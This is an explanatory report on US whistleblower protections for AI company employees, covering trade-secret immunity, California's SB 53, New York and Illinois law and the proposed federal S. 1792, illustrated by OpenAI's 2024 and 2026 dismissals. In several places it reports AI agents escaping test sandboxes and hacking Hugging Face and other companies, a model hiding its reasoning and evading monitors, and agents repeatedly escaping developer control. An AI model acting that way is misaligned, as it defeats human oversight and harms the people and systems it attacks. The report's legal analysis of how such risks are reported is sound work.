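### What trade-secret law protects

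US law would not have protected an employee who gave METR a secret design without permission. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only confidential disclosures about suspected violations of law, made to lawyers or to federal, state or local officials. It applies to liability under both state and federal trade-secret law. A separate provision covers secrets filed in court under seal.

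A researcher might have a diagram of a model that hides most of its reasoning, and suspect that her employer has lied to a regulator about it. The immunity would cover her if she showed the diagram to her lawyer or a state official to report the suspected lie. She could not rely on it if she showed the diagram to METR, even if METR promised to keep it secret and would understand it far better than either of them. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with technical staff, but she could not rely on the immunity there either, because the only officials who qualify are American.

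The list is short because lawyers have professional duties of confidentiality and officials can act on a violation of law, while anyone can call themselves a safety researcher, and some later join a competitor. Congress could add approved assessors to the list, perhaps with a legal duty of secrecy and a waiting period before they may work for a rival. OpenAI's November protocols already include "cool off periods", apparently for a similar purpose.

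The immunity protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret, but it does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing them. Employees do not need it if their company has authorised the disclosure. For Korbak and Balesni, the important question is what OpenAI had permitted them to share, and through which channels. Whether state law protects any of the three researchers depends mainly on California's law for AI whistleblowers.

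### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on the Superalignment team, after an internal investigation into leaks. The first reports did not establish what information they had allegedly leaked (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had checked a document about preparing for advanced AI for sensitive material, then sent it to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead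 of warning him. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner says he kept the company's secrets out of a document he gave to outsiders. Such disputes are likely to recur, because a researcher may judge a fact by whether it would help a competitor, while the company may treat everything unpublished as confidential. The researcher usually makes that judgement alone and learns only afterwards that the company disagrees.

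The cases differ in other ways. Aschenbrenner sought informal comments, whereas OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. Aschenbrenner also wanted the company to guard its secrets more closely, while the three researchers wanted it to give more outsiders access. There was also more reason to suspect office politics in 2024. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, and Transformer pointed out that he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. That might explain why someone wanted him gone, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on that motive.

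OpenAI has now dismissed at least five people with a background in safety work over their handling of information. That number alone does not show that it treats such staff more harshly than others. Safety researchers have more reason than most colleagues to talk to outsiders, so they have more chances to break the rules. Firings of product engineers for the same offence may also go unreported.

### Fear among staff and the need for secrecy

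Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The evidence comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an interest in the claim. The colleagues have not come forward, though fear could explain their silence. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside organisations and that it is "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. An anonymous staff survey, or a count of how often employees contacted assessors before and after October, would be more informative than either statement.

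The dismissals can frighten other staff even if OpenAI did not retaliate. If the company has proof that all three gave away secrets but keeps it private, a colleague who talks to METR every week cannot tell what they did differently from her, so her safest course is to say less. Losing such candor could be serious, since METR's first set of records from the July attack was incomplete and METR needed cooperative staff to understand how OpenAI had assembled them.

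OpenAI also has to enforce confidentiality. If it ignored breaches by safety researchers, other staff would stop sharing plans with them, as Joshua Achiam warned in the argument over the "Right to Warn" letter. Managers would probably admit fewer assessors too. But OpenAI could enforce its rules while frightening fewer people if it published the rules, gave each dismissed employee written reasons, and described the breach in general terms. For example, it could say that an employee "sent design details to an outsider on an unapproved app" without revealing the design. Such a description might still lead to a dispute over its accuracy, which is perhaps why OpenAI's lawyers would advise against it.

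Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. OpenAI's November programme sets some, and an employee on its approved list who speaks to Apollo is probably safer than Korbak was. An employee who is not on the list can still approach Apollo's researchers, but the researchers must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. If her concern is about her own managers, she may decide not to approach Apollo.

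## California's law for AI whistleblowers

California has had a whistleblower law specifically for employees of AI companies since January 1, 2026. It is part of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Most of the act concerns transparency. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the larger ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The last part of the act adds three sections to the Labor Code. Unlike section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, these sections protect some employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law.

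### Which companies and employees the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Employees of such a company can also warn about its smaller general-purpose models. But the law does not apply to a company that never reaches the threshold, however capable its models are, so it might not cover a developer that learned to do more with less computing.

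The definition of a covered employee is much narrower. It takes in only "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
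- The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The definition plainly covers a tester who checks whether a model will help with biological weapons, and it probably covers a security engineer who protects the model's weights. The sandbox engineer in the earlier example has a fair claim because the sandbox exists to prevent a loss of control, but her employer could reply that she maintains software and other people assess the risk. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. The definition also leaves out contractors and does not mention former employees.

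In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed July's statement on pacing AI development made up 8% to 10% of staff at the frontier developers. That would mean a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, most of whom presumably have jobs other than managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The law's notice requirement may help employees find out whether they are covered. A developer must either display a notice of these rights at work or send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it. A company that sends the engineer a written notice would have trouble arguing later that the law did not cover her.

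### What the warning must be about

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the transparency rules in the rest of SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate AI frauds costing $2 million each would not qualify, even though they would total $2 billion, and a collapse in a company's share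 price would not qualify either.

This excludes many of the concerns that employees have raised. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to erotic conversations in ChatGPT would not qualify, and neither would Devin Kim's report that Grok discriminated against some racial groups. Kim's warnings about biological weapons might qualify. The risk also doesn't count if the model only repeats information available in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

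The threshold applies to the possible harm. The employee does not have to show that the harm is likely, and the law sets no minimum probability. A court might accept that a 1% chance of thousands of deaths is material, but a company could argue that a tester's estimate of 1% is little more than a guess. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees, because courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

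It is often easier to report a violation than a catastrophic risk. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published framework, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk (unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith), or leaves a critical safety incident unreported for more than 15 days after discovering it. A tester who sees her company skip a test that its framework promises therefore doesn't have to argue about whether 50 people could die. But this gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break.

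### Who may receive it

SB 53 and section 1102.5 differ in several ways that could decide a case:

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees generally | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject of the report | A violation of a statute or rule | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
| Recipients outside the company | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | California's attorney general or a federal authority |
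| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The same, but the colleague must also be a covered employee |
| Punishment for a report the employer expects | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

The list of outside recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though SB 53 requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who used the public form to describe a danger that broke no law might therefore have no protection. She would be safer sending the same report to the attorney general, whose whistleblower hotline SB 53 expressly allows her to use.

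Reporting inside the company carries a similar risk. If the tester sends her warning only to a lawyer in the legal department, the company could argue that SB 53 does not cover it, because the lawyer is usually not her superior and may have no responsibility for AI risk. Copying in her manager would solve the problem.

Neither list includes journalists, nonprofits or foreign regulators. The law would not protect a report to Britain's AI Security Institute, though the institute's staff may understand the danger better than most American officials.

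SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in force, even for employees whom SB 53's definition excludes. A product engineer who learns that the company lied about its safety tests can still report the lie to a state agency under the older law. The narrow definition most harms employees outside the safety teams who see a catastrophic danger but no violation of the law.

### Proof and remedies

A developer may not make a rule or contract that prevents covered employees from giving these warnings, even if it never enforces the rule. OpenAI's old lifetime ban on criticism would have been hard to reconcile with this prohibition if it had applied to a covered employee's report to the attorney general.

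An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The burdens of proof are the same as under section 1102.5, so once she has shown that her warning contributed to the retaliation, the company needs clear and convincing evidence for its defense. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

A court can also act before the trial, and it must grant an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. That is a much lower standard than an employee must meet to win her case. When deciding on a temporary order, the court must consider whether the punishment will frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. A judge could presumably tell the company to put a dismissed tester back on the payroll within weeks, while she still has unvested shares and can still warn her colleagues. But the company may still discipline her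 for conduct unrelated to her claim, so the two sides would start arguing sooner about its real reason for punishing her.

The law's financial provisions are weaker. SB 53 offers no reward like those under the False Claims Act. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply when companies fail to publish required documents, make misleading statements, don't report incidents or don't follow their own safety frameworks, but not when they retaliate. The whistleblower section also doesn't specifically address unvested shares, which for many researchers would be the largest loss.

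SB 53 also does not mention lawsuits over trade secrets. The federal immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so a tester who sends the attorney general a secret design to show such a danger might still face a federal claim. She could argue that suing her was retaliation, but she would have to do so as a defendant. Anyone working on a government project may also have less protection, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

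### The anonymous channel

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also give covered employees a way to report internally and anonymously. Employees need only act in good faith to use it. Each month, the company must give the employee who reported an update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. To do this without learning the employee's name, it needs a two-way system, such as a website where the employee logs in with a case number.

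The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This duty does not cover officers or directors accused of wrongdoing in a report, though the law does not forbid the company from telling them. The briefings could help a board like OpenAI's in 2023, whose members said they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. Directors would hear concerns every quarter, whether or not an executive thought them worth raising. But the law does not require an independent person to prepare the briefings, and a summary can make a serious warning look routine.

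The schedule is slow compared with the pace of releases. Suppose a tester reports on January 5 that a model due out on January 20 gives usable help with a pathogen. The company could comply with the law by sending its first update in early February and briefing the directors in late March, when the model would have been on sale for two months. The tester would do better to go directly to the people who decide on the release, but that would mean giving up her anonymity.

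An anonymous tester may still be identified. If only four people have seen a test result, a report that quotes it has four possible sources. The tester could leave out details, but that would make the report harder for the company to investigate.

Outsiders find it hard to compare these channels because SB 53 does not require companies to publish their rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covered whistleblowing in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, before the law took effect. Outside experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators, using published documents and some companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after the scandal over its exit agreements.

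The policies also differ in scope. OpenAI's hotline takes anonymous reports on any subject, while the anonymous process in Anthropic's 2024 safety policy was for breaches of that policy. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against people who report misconduct, but the codes were not written for someone warning about a model that breaks no law. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 mentioned protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, whereas SB 53 does not require a danger to be imminent. None of these documents shows how a company treats the people who use its channel. OpenAI had the most complete published policy of the group but also has the most disputed dismissals.

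### The charge that the protection is an illusion

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of serious harm.

The new bill also became narrower as it went through the legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law more generally.

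In the act's opening findings, the legislature called for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks, and named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more open. This view gives some support to a narrow definition of who is protected. Safety staff are most likely to understand a catastrophic risk, and each extra person with a right to disclose confidential material makes it more likely that secrets will reach a competitor.

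But people outside a safety team may see a problem first, as Dyck and colleagues' work on fraud suggests. The law would be more useful if it covered everyone on a team like the one at OpenAI that noticed an agent's improvised message board in May 2026, whatever their jobs.

A safety tester can now warn the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law and ask a court for quick help if her employer punishes her, so "illusion" is too strong a word for her position. The word does fairly describe what the law offers a pretraining engineer who has read that California protects AI whistleblowers and assumes that this includes him. Wiener also preferred the broader bill, SB 1047, and said after the Hugging Face attack that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing it and signing a narrower law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

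### A tester who warns the attorney general

Suppose a tester at a large developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, with details she can't find anywhere else. Her manager says the safeguards will catch such requests, but she has defeated them in 6 of 50 attempts. Ten days before the release, she sends her results to the attorney general.

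Her case is strong on every point. Her job is to assess this risk, the recipient is on the list, and a pathogen could kill more than 50 people in one incident. Test results support her belief. If the company dismissed her the next week and its messages mentioned her report, she would have little trouble showing that the report contributed to her dismissal.

Small changes to the facts would weaken the claim. If the same instructions are in a published manual, the risk may not count as catastrophic. If she works for a contractor, she may not be a covered employee. If she also sends the results to a reporter, the company can argue it dismissed her for that, and it wins if it proves it would have dismissed her even without her report to the state. A tester who found only that the model was "getting scary" would probably fail the requirement that the danger be specific.

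She would have more protection if the company's framework promised two weeks of biological testing and the company had done only three days, because she could then report a violation as well as a danger. Section 1102.5 would also protect her, even if a court decided that she was not a covered employee.

SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate or answer her report, and it gives the office no power to hold back a model's release. The office may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. It could also ask a court to act under older laws, but probably not within ten days.

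### The October 2026 dismissals

SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment teams, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A court would probably treat those two as covered employees, but less is known about Wang's duties.

Their contact with outside researchers is not protected, because METR and Redwood Research are private nonprofits with no authority over OpenAI's staff. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that was the whole reason, SB 53 gives him no claim, even if he revealed no secrets. This is odd, because OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the kind of danger the law addresses.

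The researchers would have a stronger claim based on what they told their own managers. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni discussed his proposal on model designs with a board member and a senior executive. The law covers warnings to superiors, but the content of these might not qualify. A message that a particular model hid its reasoning, could break into well-defended systems and had already evaded the other monitors might describe a specific danger, but an argument that the whole industry should avoid a class of designs probably would not.

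Their public statements would add little to a claim under the law. Before the dismissals, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang had warned about rushing towards AI that improves itself. Neither post went to a recipient on the law's list or described a specific danger. The letter of October 8 came after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them.

If an internal warning contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI could still argue that it would have dismissed the three anyway for mishandling information. SB 53 does not protect contact with METR, so OpenAI could cite that contact as its independent reason. It would need to show clearly which rule they broke and that it enforces the rule against others. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies it meant, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.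 OpenAI said in a public statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The result would depend on facts that neither side has disclosed:

- What did the three write to their managers about particular models, and when?
- Had the people who decided on the dismissals read it?
- Did any warning say that OpenAI was breaking its published framework? If so, section 1102.5 might apply as well.
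- What was the "breach of trust" that OpenAI says went beyond the researchers' letter?
- Had any of them reported to the attorney general? Such reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders would not know.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, within days of the dismissals (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). No public evidence connects the two events. But section 1102.5 would have forbidden OpenAI from dismissing someone because it expected them to tell Bonta's investigators about a violation, even if they had not yet done so. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

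### New York and Illinois

Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry. It protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must usually try in good faith to tell the employer.

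New York's general law therefore protects more people than SB 53, California's law for AI whistleblowers. A pretraining engineer in Manhattan who warned a state agency that a model might break into a single hospital would have a reasonable claim. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the same engineer in San Francisco, both because of his role and because the harm would be too small.

Illinois also relies on a general statute. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, or threaten to report, what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger. Both states' laws are of limited use to AI whistleblowers because most frontier developers' staff work in California.

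### The first year

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower sections and no known penalty under the rest of the act. The number of employees who have reported to the attorney general is unknown. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report of combined, anonymised information about these disclosures. The reports could show whether employees are using the law, but probably not whether anyone lost a job for doing so.

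The first widely noticed public accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, which claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models able to work independently over long periods, and that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this ability. An employee who had seen the internal discussion could have told the attorney general how confident the advisers were. That would have been a report of a possible violation, so the employee would not have needed to show a danger of 50 deaths.

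The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho noted. The attack apparently killed and injured nobody, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. An employee who had foreseen the attack and warned about it could still have been protected, because employees may warn about harm that could happen, while companies have to report harm that has happened or certain kinds of deception by a model. If she had reasonable cause to think that escaped agents might do $1 billion of damage, it would not matter that they did less.

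In August OpenAI, which had opposed Wiener's earlier bill in 2024, called for a stronger SB 53. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing and better protection against models that get around internal security. None of the proposals quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* concerned whistleblowers.

When California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, he relied mainly on older laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Some of the accusations still sound like violations of SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. The older laws let him ask a court to change how OpenAI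 tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

The complaint also shows why the state needs information from insiders. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

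Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI employees who respond are in a better position than most people who have considered reporting a danger at an AI company, because the state has already named laws it thinks OpenAI broke. An employee with evidence on those points can more easily show reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Section 1102.5 would then protect her whether or not safety is part of her job.

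## The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or S. 1792, would protect AI workers on the same terms across the country. An engineer who warns a state agency about a dangerous model now has different rights in San Francisco, Manhattan and Chicago. Six senators, three from each party, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, as lead sponsor.

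### What the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
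- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The reporter needs only to reasonably believe that one of these has occurred. The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so it would cover the pretraining engineer whom SB 53 probably leaves out. It sets no minimum size for the company or the model, so it would also cover businesses that only use AI, such as a hospital with a diagnostic system.

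Under the bill, a whistleblower can report a problem inside the company to a supervisor or to anyone working there who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix it. Outside the company, they can report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who help with an official investigation. Unlike New York's law, it does not require employees to report to their employer first.

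Journalists and nonprofits such as METR are not on the list, so the bill would not have protected Tomek Korbak's contact with METR. It may not protect disclosures to directors either, since directors oversee a company but do not necessarily work for it. A warning like the memo on weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote in 2023 and shared with OpenAI board members could therefore be unprotected.

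### Why the danger standard matters most

Without the words "substantial and specific danger" in its definition of an AI violation, the bill would help few of the people who have warned about AI. The rest of that definition requires a violation of federal law, and few federal laws deal with dangerous models. The definition of a security vulnerability concerns outsiders gaining access to the technology. Without those words, neither definition would cover a tester's finding that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

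The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A small chance of a very serious harm might therefore qualify, though nobody knows how a court would apply these factors to a kind of accident that has never happened. The standard has no threshold like SB 53's, so a warning that a model might break into one hospital's network could qualify.

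Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose a danger. The bill's text is slightly narrower, because the employee must reasonably believe that someone failed to respond to the danger appropriately. If the first employee to discover a danger tells her manager that day, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, and its lawyers could argue that she reported no violation. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

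### An employee who foresees an escape

The breach of Hugging Face became public on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. As Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, noted, OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. Suppose the sandbox engineer from the earlier example had seen such an escape coming. Under current California law, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law, or that the escape could cause a catastrophe on SB 53's scale. Under S. 1792, her case might go like this:

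1. On Thursday she tells her manager that the model could get out through the channel for software updates. He says the test will start on Monday anyway. She now has grounds to think that the company is not responding appropriately.
2. On Friday she writes to a Senate committee, naming the flaw and the date. She does not have to show that anyone has broken a law, or that the damage could reach $1 billion.
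3. The company dismisses her the following week. She files a complaint with the Labor Department, which would follow the procedure that Congress created for airline whistleblowers. That procedure gives her 90 days to file.
4. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company then faces the same burden of proof as under California law.
5. If the department has reached no final decision after 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

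The test would still start on Monday. The bill does not require the committee to answer her letter, and it gives nobody the power to postpone a test. Its value in this case depends on whether the committee's staff read the letter quickly and can put pressure on the company over a weekend.

Contractors' staff could benefit most from S. 1792, because SB 53 does not cover them. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. It said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Under S. 1792, a technician at the partner firm could have reported the open connection to a regulator, and the firm could not lawfully have fired her for it. But if Anthropic had responded by dropping the firm as a supplier, the bill would probably not have helped, because it protects only individuals.

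### What a whistleblower could recover

An employee who wins would get her job back at the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. A researcher on $300,000 a year who wins after 18 months would receive $900,000 in back pay, before interest. If she also lost $2 million in unvested shares, she might recover their value as damages or resume earning them when she returns to work. The bill does not mention equity, so the company could dispute either claim.

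The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit for a claim as six years. Most people would probably have less time, because the bill also bars a lawsuit more than three years after the employee learned the important facts, and someone who loses her job usually learns them quickly. She would also have to meet the 90-day deadline at the Labor Department before she could sue.

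Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and an arbitration agreement could not keep them from using them. If the Act had been law in 2025, Devin Kim could have taken a claim under it to court even if he had agreed to arbitrate disputes with xAI. OpenAI's old exit agreement also could not have deprived a former researcher of protection for writing to a senator, though it could still have kept her from criticising the company on television.

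### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's committee on health, education, labor and pensions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of it. Grassley's main argument was that companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting. He also said that whistleblowers help Congress keep up with a fast-moving industry, in a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025). (Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is the bill's other leading sponsor.)

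In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered a nearly identical version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The original bill already covers contractors, although they credited the amendment with adding that protection. There is no public report that the amendment has become law.

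That month a House draft called the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put its rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act, which has no whistleblower section.

Grassley tried again in late September, asking the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can stop by objecting. The attempt failed, but press coverage does not identify who objected or why. The objection may have had little to do with whistleblowers. In the last week before the election campaign, senators from both parties blocked a series of unrelated bills, including a child safety bill (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). Talks on a wider AI safety bill were also stalling (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan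 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

S. 1792 was still pending on November 5, and there is no public report of a vote since. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which need not hurt the bill's chances, since three of its six original sponsors are Democrats.

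### What the bill leaves out

Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far but say it does not address every pressure that keeps AI staff quiet. They want Congress to borrow remedies from other federal whistleblower laws, which contain several provisions that the bill lacks.

The bill would make silence clauses that waive its rights unenforceable, but it would not penalise a company for putting one in a contract, whereas the SEC can impose penalties for such clauses. This matters because OpenAI's exit terms worked as a threat. An employee who reads that she may not contact the government is unlikely to know that federal law has made the clause void.

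The bill also gives no immunity to someone who shows an official a trade secret, such as a secret design, and it protects only "lawful" acts. Existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to reports of a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 counts an inadequate response to a danger as an "AI violation", but it does not make that response illegal. A company could therefore argue that the immunity did not cover the engineer's letter, that sending it was unlawful, and that S. 1792 did not protect her either. A sentence extending the immunity to reports covered by the bill would solve this.

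### Whether to pay whistleblowers

S. 1792 offers no cash awards. Under the SEC's program, whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024.

Awards on this scale could change a researcher's decision. In the earlier illustrative example, objecting cost the researcher $500,000 on average. Suppose her report had a 5% chance of leading to a $50 million penalty, of which she would receive 20%. The expected award would be $500,000, enough to offset the cost.

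An award of this kind is a share of a penalty, so if a company runs a dangerous test without breaking any law, the whistleblower gets nothing. The FRONTIER Act would create penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. A company that went 100 days without a required audit could owe $100 million, so an SEC-style award could reach $30 million. But Congress would have to write such an award into law, and whistleblowers would be more likely to receive one for reporting a missed audit than for warning of an escape.

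Some AI employees can already seek an award. The Legal 500 points out that the False Claims Act would apply if an AI company defrauded the government. An employee might have a claim if her company lied about safety tests to win a federal contract.

Large awards might also attract weak or self-interested claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Tips earn nothing unless they lead to a penalty, but officials still have to sort through them. The research on the False Claims Act described earlier found no sign that larger awards mainly attracted baseless lawsuits. That finding is more reassuring for fraud claims, which documents can usually settle, than for predictions of what a model might do, which are harder to check.

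A more serious problem is that an employee who expects a share of the penalty may gain by waiting until a small violation becomes a large one. In AI, the most valuable warning comes before anything has gone wrong. A fixed payment for warnings that lead a company or regulator to correct a serious danger would better encourage people to speak up early, although someone would have to judge which warnings deserved it. Restoring the company stock that a dismissed employee loses would be simpler and would not reward waiting.

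### Objections to the bill

Companies have reason to worry that whistleblower reports could expose their secrets. Any of the 535 members of Congress could receive a report, and the bill sets no rules for how their offices must store it. A description of a new training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign government. An employee can often explain a danger without such details, as William Saunders argued in the debate over the "Right to Warn" letter, but the bill does not require her to leave them out. Congress could require secure channels for technical material without reducing anyone's right to report.

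Some of the bill's terms are also vague. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether delaying a test by one week, when a full repair takes three, is an appropriate response. Under the reasonable-belief standard, a jury would not have to decide which engineer was right, but a manager could not be sure in advance which complaints the law protected.

The definition of AI is also broad, including any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which might cover a bank's software for approving loans. The bill tries to exclude common products with embedded AI, such as word processors, but the exclusion does not clearly apply to every part of the definition. Senator Rand Paul objected to similar breadth in September 2026, when he blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into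 software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because S. 1792 would only restrict how companies treat people who report problems, without requiring anyone to redesign a product.

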